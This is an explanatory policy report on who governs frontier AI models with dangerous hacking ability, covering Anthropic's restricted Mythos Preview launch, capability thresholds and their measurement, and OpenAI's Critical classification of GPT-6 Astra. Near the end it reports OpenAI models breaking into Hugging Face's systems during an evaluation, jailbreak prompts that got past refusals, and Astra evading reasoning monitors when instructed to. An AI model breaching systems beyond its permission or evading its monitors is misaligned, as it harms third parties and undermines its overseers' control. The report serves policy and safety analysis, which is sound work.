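# Frontier AI models that cross a dangerous cyber-capability threshold: who governs them, and who could

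## What governing a cyber-capability threshold would involve

A cyber-capability threshold is a stated level of skill at attacking computer systems above which a developer or government intends to treat an AI model differently. Much of the current debate about such thresholds starts from 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced that its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model to the public and would instead give access to a selected group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

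Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that the roughly 50 users included government agencies such as the US National Security Agency. Participants were to find and fix weaknesses in their own code, and in open-source code that many others rely on, before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a public report within 90 days.

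According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), only organisations on an initial allow-list could use the model. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic ran automated monitors for misuse but did not let them block anything, so that defenders could work without interruption. Much of the protection against misuse therefore depended on vetting. Before the end of the month, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access through a contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

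Anthropic was not following a written rule when it restricted the model's launch. A footnote in its *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the model, states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing such capabilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic had never formally planned to put this version on general sale, and that it chose the restricted launch after feedback from an even smaller group of testers.

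Nobody outside the company had a legally binding say. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from that April, claims that no regulator could have demanded the restriction and no government could have stopped a general release. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is less certain, because governments can stretch their general powers to cover new technologies, and in June 2026 the US government used export law against two Anthropic models. In April, it had no dedicated procedure under which an office could receive an application and refuse it.

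The White House did have influence. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that it opposed Anthropic's plan to give some 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Officials cited security and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the newcomers without hindering the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was talking with the government about adding parties, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither account mentions a legal order. At the time, the administration was testing the model while fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations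 in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of what the company described as close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. It remains unclear whether the White House's objection delayed that list or changed who was on it.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to take over a company's network unaided. A compute threshold is a cutoff that a rule-maker sets for the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

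Training compute appeals to legislators as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But it is only a proxy for hacking ability. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly at hacking, and better tools can make a model more capable without any additional training. Ability itself can be measured only by testing a model after it is built, and only to the extent that the test brings it out. Mythos Preview's outside testers found that it was still improving when it reached the limit they had set on how much text it could process, so their scores were a lower bound on its ability.

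Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before release. Its most useful result is an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with tools already available. Restricted access means releasing a model, or its strongest cyber functions, only to chosen users, as Anthropic did. This option lasts only while the developer keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. A developer can no longer withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

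Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as energy, water, finance, health and communications. A water or power company runs two kinds of network, which talk of AI "taking down the grid" tends to blur. The office network carries email, billing and staff records. The control systems, which engineers call operational technology, open breakers, run pumps and dose chemicals. An intruder in the office network can steal data and stop billing. To make the plant do something dangerous, the intruder normally has to reach the control systems, which operators try, with mixed success, to keep separate from the office network.

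An attack on office computers can still disrupt physical operations, even when the control systems are separate. In May 2021 criminals hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. But attacking control systems takes different skills from attacking office networks. An early version of Mythos Preview got through a simulated corporate network but failed on a simulated control-system environment. Anthropic reported in May that the model had solved both of the simulated attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, but did not say whether either involved control systems.

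### The six questions

Whether anybody governs a threshold of this kind depends on the answers to six questions.

1. Who defines the line?
2. Who measures whether a model has crossed it?
3. Whom must the developer tell?
4. Who decides what happens next?
5. What must follow, and under what penalty?
6. Whom does the rule reach?

Aircraft certification in the United States settles each of these questions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the threshold in published airworthiness standards. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer does most of the measuring through analyses and flight tests that the FAA reviews, and the FAA may authorise the manufacturer's staff to make some findings on its behalf. After approval,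 the manufacturer must report certain failures and defects, generally within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The FAA decides whether to issue a type certificate, which covers the design, and can ground the type later. Airlines cannot lawfully carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and the FAA can fine those who fly one anyway. The rules apply to civil aircraft, while the armed forces are responsible for military ones. International agreements extend the system abroad by letting national authorities rely on one another's work.

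A company can build and fly a prototype of a new design before any of this is complete, under a separate experimental certificate that forbids carrying paying passengers. It faces the full test when it wants to carry the public.

A regime can have an answer to every governance question and still fail, as aircraft certification did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment of the flight-control software involved to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, so Boeing, which had the most to lose from a bad result, was largely assessing its own software. After the second crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the FAA, which had certified it, followed on 13 March.

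For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the answer to most of these questions is Anthropic. The company's policy had no cyber threshold that required the restriction, so it judged the matter as it went. It measured the model itself and voluntarily gave versions to outside testers, including government organisations. It briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect US infrastructure from attack, but Axios reported no duty to do so. Anthropic decided to restrict access, on terms that it wrote and could change, and no penalty had been fixed in advance for a general release. The arrangement also did not bind other developers. OpenAI was finalising a similar model at the time and, according to Axios, planned to release it only to a small set of companies, under its own programme.

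Regulating AI models like aircraft would also raise a timing problem. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems, and announced the model six weeks later. A rule that takes effect at public release, as a type certificate in practice does, would not have covered those six weeks. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them the way an authority can ground aircraft already sold.

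### Three meanings of "no framework applies"

Commentators often sum up the April case by saying that no framework applied. The phrase covers three claims with different consequences.

In the simplest case, no rule exists, which was roughly the US federal position on releasing a cyber-capable model. President Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded it, and bills such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 had stalled in committee, according to Just Security.

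Or the speaker may mean that rules exist but are voluntary. Developers publish policies on dangerous capabilities and can rewrite them. CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, tests frontier models before release under agreements that companies choose to sign. These arrangements constrain those who intend to keep them, and Project Glasswing is evidence that some do, but outsiders cannot enforce them.

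The remaining possibility is a binding rule that either doesn't cover the model or gives nobody the power to stop it. A rule may not cover a model because the developer is abroad, uses the model only in-house, or has already published the weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do but don't let regulators halt a release. The Trump administration has meanwhile proposed that federal law preempt, or override, state regulation in this area. The European Union's AI Act is harder to classify. It obliges providers to reduce "systemic" risks, including cyber risks, but Just Security complains that neither the act nor its guidance specifies by how much or by what means. The powers to enforce those duties took effect only on 2 August 2026, nearly four months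 after the Mythos decision.

These three situations need different remedies. Where there is no rule, a legislature has to write one. A voluntary commitment needs an outside check and consequences for breaking it. A law that doesn't go far enough needs amending, which is usually less work. All three can apply to the same model. In April, Mythos Preview was subject to a California disclosure law and a company policy that did not call for the restriction, but no federal licensing requirement.

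### The case for leaving the choice with the company

On one reading, nothing went wrong in April. A company found its own product dangerous, held it back without being ordered to, briefed the government and gave defenders a head start. It then widened access as its safeguards improved. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the later steps. The company first released Claude Fable 5 broadly with dual-use cyber work blocked, then made Mythos 5 available inside security products whose users receive a patch or an alert but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic's first progress report, published on 22 May and also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), credited the company and its partners with finding more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla with fixing 271 in a single version of Firefox.

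The argument from speed is even stronger. Graham expected rivals to match the model within six to eighteen months. If the lead is six months, a licensing office that takes three months to approve a list of defenders would use up half of that time. A flat ban above some capability threshold would have done more harm, because the skill that finds vulnerabilities for attackers also finds them for defenders. The best-documented official intervention that spring was an attempt to limit the number of defenders.

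How much the head start helped is less clear. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 public fixes against the 37,966 findings that Anthropic claimed. That comparison understates the repairs. The dashboard behind those figures covered open-source software when Anthropic introduced it, so repairs that the partners made to their own products would not show up, and some open-source fixes go out without a notice. Even so, far more flaws have been found than fixed. That weakens the claim that restraint worked, but it lends little support to the rival claim, because a regulator with full power over the release would have relied on the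 same overworked volunteers for fixes.

There is also a dispute about whether Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objected to a company withholding the details and asking for trust. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that UK AISI had independently judged the model's cyber capabilities a step up. It places the novelty in exploiting flaws more than in finding them, so the two judgements may not conflict. But outsiders still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to publish to settle the question.

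*Too Dangerous to Deploy* says the list left out schools, hospitals and utilities without the means to defend themselves, and European allies who asked why a private American firm was making decisions that affected their security. The June expansion partly addressed this by adding power, water and health organisations. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology approved of the expansion but asked, in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and choose whom to invite. Anthropic had partly conceded the point in April, when it wrote that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for the work of securing software in the medium term. It made no such suggestion about the decision to release a model.

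## How the threshold is defined and measured

No cyber threshold for AI models is generally accepted, and developers set most of the thresholds in use for themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds in force in January 2026. Several of them refer to zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

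| Line | Attacker assumed | Target or type of attack | Baseline | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None named | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or flaws useful in real operations | Existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | None named | Many hardened, critical real-world systems | None named | Builds working zero-day exploits without human help, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
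| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | None named | Sophisticated, destructive attacks | None named | Significantly enhances or automates them |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | None named | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" | None named | Gives "sufficient uplift" |
| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled, with roughly undergraduate knowledge | New, high-value flaws | Other public research and tools | Helps find flaws and automates their exploitation |
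| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | None named | Gives "meaningful uplift" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Major flaws for the novice, hardened targets for the expert | None named | Gives the novice "meaningful uplift", or enables the expert to run new kinds of attack |
| G42 | None named | Secured or unsecured targets, with critical damage possible | None named | Automates powerful attacks |

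Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not assign a risk level to cyber capabilities. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026, shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview.

These thresholds would classify the same model differently. A model that can take over a small water company's poorly maintained network but fails against a well-run bank could cross G42's threshold, which covers unsecured targets. It could still fall short of OpenAI's High threshold unless it could also find and exploit useful flaws on its own. Microsoft's thresholds concern help to unskilled people, so they can cover a model that turns a novice into a competent intruder but needs the novice to keep correcting it. That model would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a model to work without human intervention or from a broad goal alone.

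Uplift also needs a baseline, and only Amazon's threshold specifies one. That baseline rises as public tools improve. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, the closed model offers little beyond public tools, so a model above Amazon's threshold in April could be below it by winter without having changed. Jackson and colleagues object to comparisons with earlier AI models because danger can grow in small steps, each of which looks acceptable next to the last.

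A model's improvement over its predecessor can also look more informative than it is. David Mussington, a former senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, writes in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times on a Firefox benchmark, compared with two for the previous generation. This is striking progress, but regulators can't tell from it how much faster a skilled attacker would work with Mythos than without it.

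A few developers have tried defining the threshold with numbers. Magic, a coding start-up, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's framework refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. The other thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "sufficient", which the developer interprets when a result is borderline.

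### How testers measure a model

The easiest test to run is a set of knowledge questions on subjects such as cryptography, network protocols and malware. A computer can mark the answers, so developers can repeat the test throughout training. But a model that knows how an attack works may still be unable to carry it out.

Capture-the-flag tasks test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a system. The tester sets up a system with a weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. The model runs commands, reads the results and tries again until it finds the flag or uses up its budget. Nobody has to judge whether the attack worked, because only a successful attack reveals the flag. UK AISI's suite has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-tier tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according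 to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later expert-tier figures of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two published figures for Mythos differ by more than the 2.8 points between the two models. A 70% threshold would have put Mythos above the line in the earlier report and below it in this one.

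Each of these tasks tests one skill, but an intruder has to combine many. Testers therefore build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must complete an attack from start to finish. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, has a private set of scenarios called *CyScenarioBench*, which also scores how well a model chooses between possible paths, keeps to its constraints and recovers from unexpected conditions.

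Some testers don't plant weaknesses for the model to find. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model current commercial software and hardware and a goal, such as running code on a server, with no guarantee that the goal is achievable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests run with OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database system and in a mobile device. It solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. A threshold that refers to "hard" or "expert" tasks therefore depends on a prediction of how difficult they will be for a model, which may be wrong.

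No benchmark directly measures "meaningful uplift", so experts then have to judge whether the scores meet the threshold. Astra also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's sandbox, the barrier that contains such attacks, was switched off. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Competent reviewers relying only on Irregular's findings could disagree about whether the model had built zero-days for "many hardened real-world critical systems", as OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

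### UK AISI's 32-step attack

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates the takeover of a company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the April tests, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

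UK AISI also has a seven-step range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The table combines results from AISI's April and May 2026 reports, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Full runs of The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Not completed |
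| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | 3% to 56%, or 7% to 65% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |

The figures for the newer Mythos Preview come from UK AISI's May update, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Counting steps gives a finer comparison than counting full runs. The early version of Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16.

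All these scores depend on how much computation the tester uses. UK AISI's paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. A threshold based on a score is incomplete unless it also specifies the amount of computation, because a tester could move a model across the threshold by using more.

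The institute also tracks how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete by itself. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute does not yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, had ten security professionals work on tasks for comparison and separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

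A threshold set at four times the current task length is two doublings away, which is 16 months on the November estimate and a little over nine on the February one. If the February estimate is right, a legislature that relied on the November one would have over half a year less to prepare than it expected.

### What ten runs can settle

The intervals in the table cover the true success rates that could plausibly have produced each result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

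If a law covered any model that completes The Last Ones in at least half of its runs, neither Mythos result would show whether the model was covered, since both intervals include 50%. In a ten-run test, only a score of 0 or 1 would show with this degree of confidence that a model was below the threshold, and only 9 or 10 would show that it was above. Any score from 2 to 8 would be inconclusive, so the law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to prove that its model was below the threshold, the early Mythos would be covered despite completing only 3 of 10 runs. If a regulator had to prove that the model was above it, the newer Mythos would not be covered despite completing 6 of 10.

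The apparent improvement between the two versions is also uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, two equally able versions would show a gap at least that wide in about 37% of such comparisons. More runs would help. Thirty successes in 100 runs, for example, would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%, but that many runs could take ten billion tokens.

Reliability may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the early Mythos result was already alarming for any network that would let an intruder keep trying. A rule could treat a single full success as the trigger. Ten runs would then usually catch a model with a 30% success rate, but they would miss one with a 10% success rate in about a third of tests. On a real network,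 each failure may also alert the defenders, so reliability still matters somewhat.

The intervals reflect only random variation between runs on one network. Even after many more runs of The Last Ones, UK AISI would not know how a model would perform on a network with a different layout.

### Industrial control systems

The early Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence about its ability to attack control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computing sections and never showed what it could do to the industrial equipment. UK AISI reported in May that the newer version got past those sections and finished the range.

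Mussington proposed a trigger based on this kind of test. He wrote that frontier models averaged 1.3 of 7 steps on realistic industrial scenarios and suggested that governments move from monitoring to active defence once models reach 4 of 7. The newer Mythos completed all seven steps of Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, so its best result is well above that threshold. Its average would reach 4 only if the other seven runs averaged at least about 2.7 steps. Mussington does not specify whether the best result or the average should count.

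In October 2026 the security firm Frenos published a much larger study of attack planning against water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks its 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 runs in a simulator. Frenos did not name the ten models. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the planning results by type:

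| Type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best of two foreign open-weight models | 36.2% |
| Best of two US open-weight models | 5.2% |

The best foreign open-weight model here beat half of the frontier group, so a rule based only on the "frontier" label would misjudge which models are dangerous.

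Frenos sells security to industrial operators, and nobody else can repeat its comparison without the models' names. The 90% figure also refers to a narrow task. The researchers gave each model the target, its existing access, the available actions and the goal, and the model had to put the steps in order. A simulator checked whether the plan would have worked. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed privileges that the attacker did not have. If Frenos divided the planning attempts evenly, each model had about 250, so chance would shift a score near 90% by only about four points either way. Frenos measured an easier task than UK AISI did, but much more precisely.

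Booz Allen, a US government contractor, gave the models it tested less information and more realistic surroundings. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices and real controllers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that models given only the boundaries of the network reached all eight attack goals, including control of a robotic arm, though a person had to approve any physical action. One model got from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen, like Frenos, reported on its own test.

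The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols. In May the industrial-security firm Dragos described a similar case outside the laboratory, in which an attacker using mainly Anthropic's Claude had mapped the networks of several Mexican government organisations and picked out a management interface in the water sector. Dragos found no new exploit and no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, but the AI had reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. Neither case would cross a threshold that depends on discovering new flaws, as Amazon's does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by an industry body, lists help with exploiting known flaws as a risk, alongside new kinds of attack.

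Attacks on the controllers themselves still seem to need experts. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes an experiment by the security firm Forescout in which AI helped researchers adapt an exploit for industrial controllers, but they had to contribute considerable expertise. They expect such work to require less expertise in future.

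### What a score leaves open

UK AISI's ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. Irregular's results suggest that leaving out defenders matters. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on its narrower tasks rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection, which a range without defenders does not test.

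An attack that a cyber range would score as a failure can still do harm in a working plant. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) explains that industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even an unsuccessful attempt could interrupt a service. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) finds that much research on AI security leaves out conditions such as legacy equipment, continuous operation and short windows for safe intervention. Some of these conditions hinder the attacker and others the defender, so it is difficult to say whether laboratory scores are too high or too low.

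Mussington's main objection to model tests concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, divides up the work and feeds results back. He cites a research project, AgentFlow, that wrapped a mid-tier open-weight model in such software and found ten zero-days in Google Chrome, which Google confirmed. He argues that evaluators should test the combination of model, harness and computing power. A developer may test its model honestly with its own tools and find it safely below a threshold, and a month later somebody else may use better tools to bring the same model above it. This is a good reason to test with the strongest available harness, but the model still matters, because UK AISI's comparisons show large differences between models.

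Testers often switch off the safeguards that ordinary users would face, such as filters that block requests to write an exploit, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. The resulting scores indicate what a thief with a copy of the model could do, and may greatly overstate what a paying customer could. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran two exploit benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra this way. Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench, but the benchmark supplies known flaws in a browser component, along with their patches and debugging tools. OpenAI also warned that the model might have seen these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different one.

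### Estimating risk instead of ability

Jackson and colleagues argue that the same ability can be tolerable in one setting and intolerable in another, a difference that a yes-or-no capability threshold cannot express. They propose defining thresholds as probabilities of harm, calculated with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. New evidence about one variable can then be used to update the probabilities of the others.

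In an invented example, a model is either strong, completing a range in 50% of runs, or weak, completing it in 10%, and the evaluators start out thinking the two equally likely. The model then completes 3 of 10 runs. A strong model would get that result 11.7% of the time and a weak one 5.7%, so the probability that the model is strong rises to 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 5.7), or 67%. If it had completed 6 of 10, the probability would have risen to 99.9%.

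Next, suppose that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and that half of the water companies he might attack are poorly defended. With a strong model's help he succeeds against 40% of the poorly defended companies and 5% of the others, an average of 22.5%. With a weak model's help the average is 5.5%, and without any AI it is 3%. After a test result of 6 in 10, the chance that his attack succeeds is 0.2 × 22.5% + 0.8 × 3%, or 6.9%. Other cases follow in the same way:

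| Situation | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 5.2% |
| After 3 of 10 | 5.8% |
| After 6 of 10 | 6.9% |
| After 6 of 10, no safeguards | 22.5% |
| After 6 of 10, no safeguards, only a fifth of companies poorly defended | 12.0% |

A threshold based only on capability would treat the last three rows alike. In the network, removing the safeguards more than triples the risk, and better defences then cut it almost in half. Analysts can vary each input in turn to see which precaution reduces the risk most.

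Many of the inputs are guesses, which weakens this approach. If a regulator set the limit at 10%, the model in the third row would pass. But if the attacker's chance of defeating the safeguards were 50% instead of 20%, the risk would be 12.8% and the same model would fail. Nobody has good data on that chance, so a developer that preferred the 20% estimate could defend it. Capability tests also involve judgement, but an outsider can at least rerun them.

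Jackson and colleagues concede that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree about how bad the threats are, and that there is no record of past catastrophes to check a network's predictions against. Simple networks with only success and failure as outcomes don't capture partial successes, and networks need updating as attackers and models change. The method has still proved useful for rare, costly accidents such as ship collisions and chain reactions in chemical plants. The paper's worked case is phishing, for which there is more evidence than for attacks on power stations.

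Even a perfect estimate would not determine how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues call that a societal question and note that most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks do not control the technology.

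## What developers' own rules require, and who checks them

In practice, developers decide how much risk from their own models is acceptable. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is an unusually well-documented example because the company had written its rule more than a year earlier and published its reasoning at each step.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

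OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who decides.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first test to release

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score at which a model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The advisory group can then request a closer expert review. It weighs all the evidence, so no single score determines the classification.

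OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI was also responding to a breach in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.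 It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the company would have slowed down because of Astra's test results alone.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

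Irregular's outside tests had produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the Critical classification depended heavily on OpenAI's own tests. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described two in detail but did not name them because the flaws might still be unpatched. A company trying to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two were not enough, but OpenAI applied the label and took on heavier obligations.

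Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The revision was still under way on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra.

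OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the halt rule more closely than its wording, so whether it complied depends on how strictly one reads the rule. It stopped work that did not meet the new requirements and restarted it once it met them, which is the purpose of the rule. It could also argue that the rule did not apply until 1 September, when it classified the model. But smaller-scale training continued in August on a model that the company already suspected was Critical, and it published a description of its new controls without a general standard that outsiders could check them against.

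The safeguards had to cover both people misusing Astra and the model taking harmful actions on its own. OpenAI planned for three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters and account restrictions, and ran monitors that read the model's reasoning and could stop its work.

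In a test using prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The test left out the further filters in the released product. Four outside companies tested the model together with its safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

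Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, because Astra broke security restrictions less often in tests.

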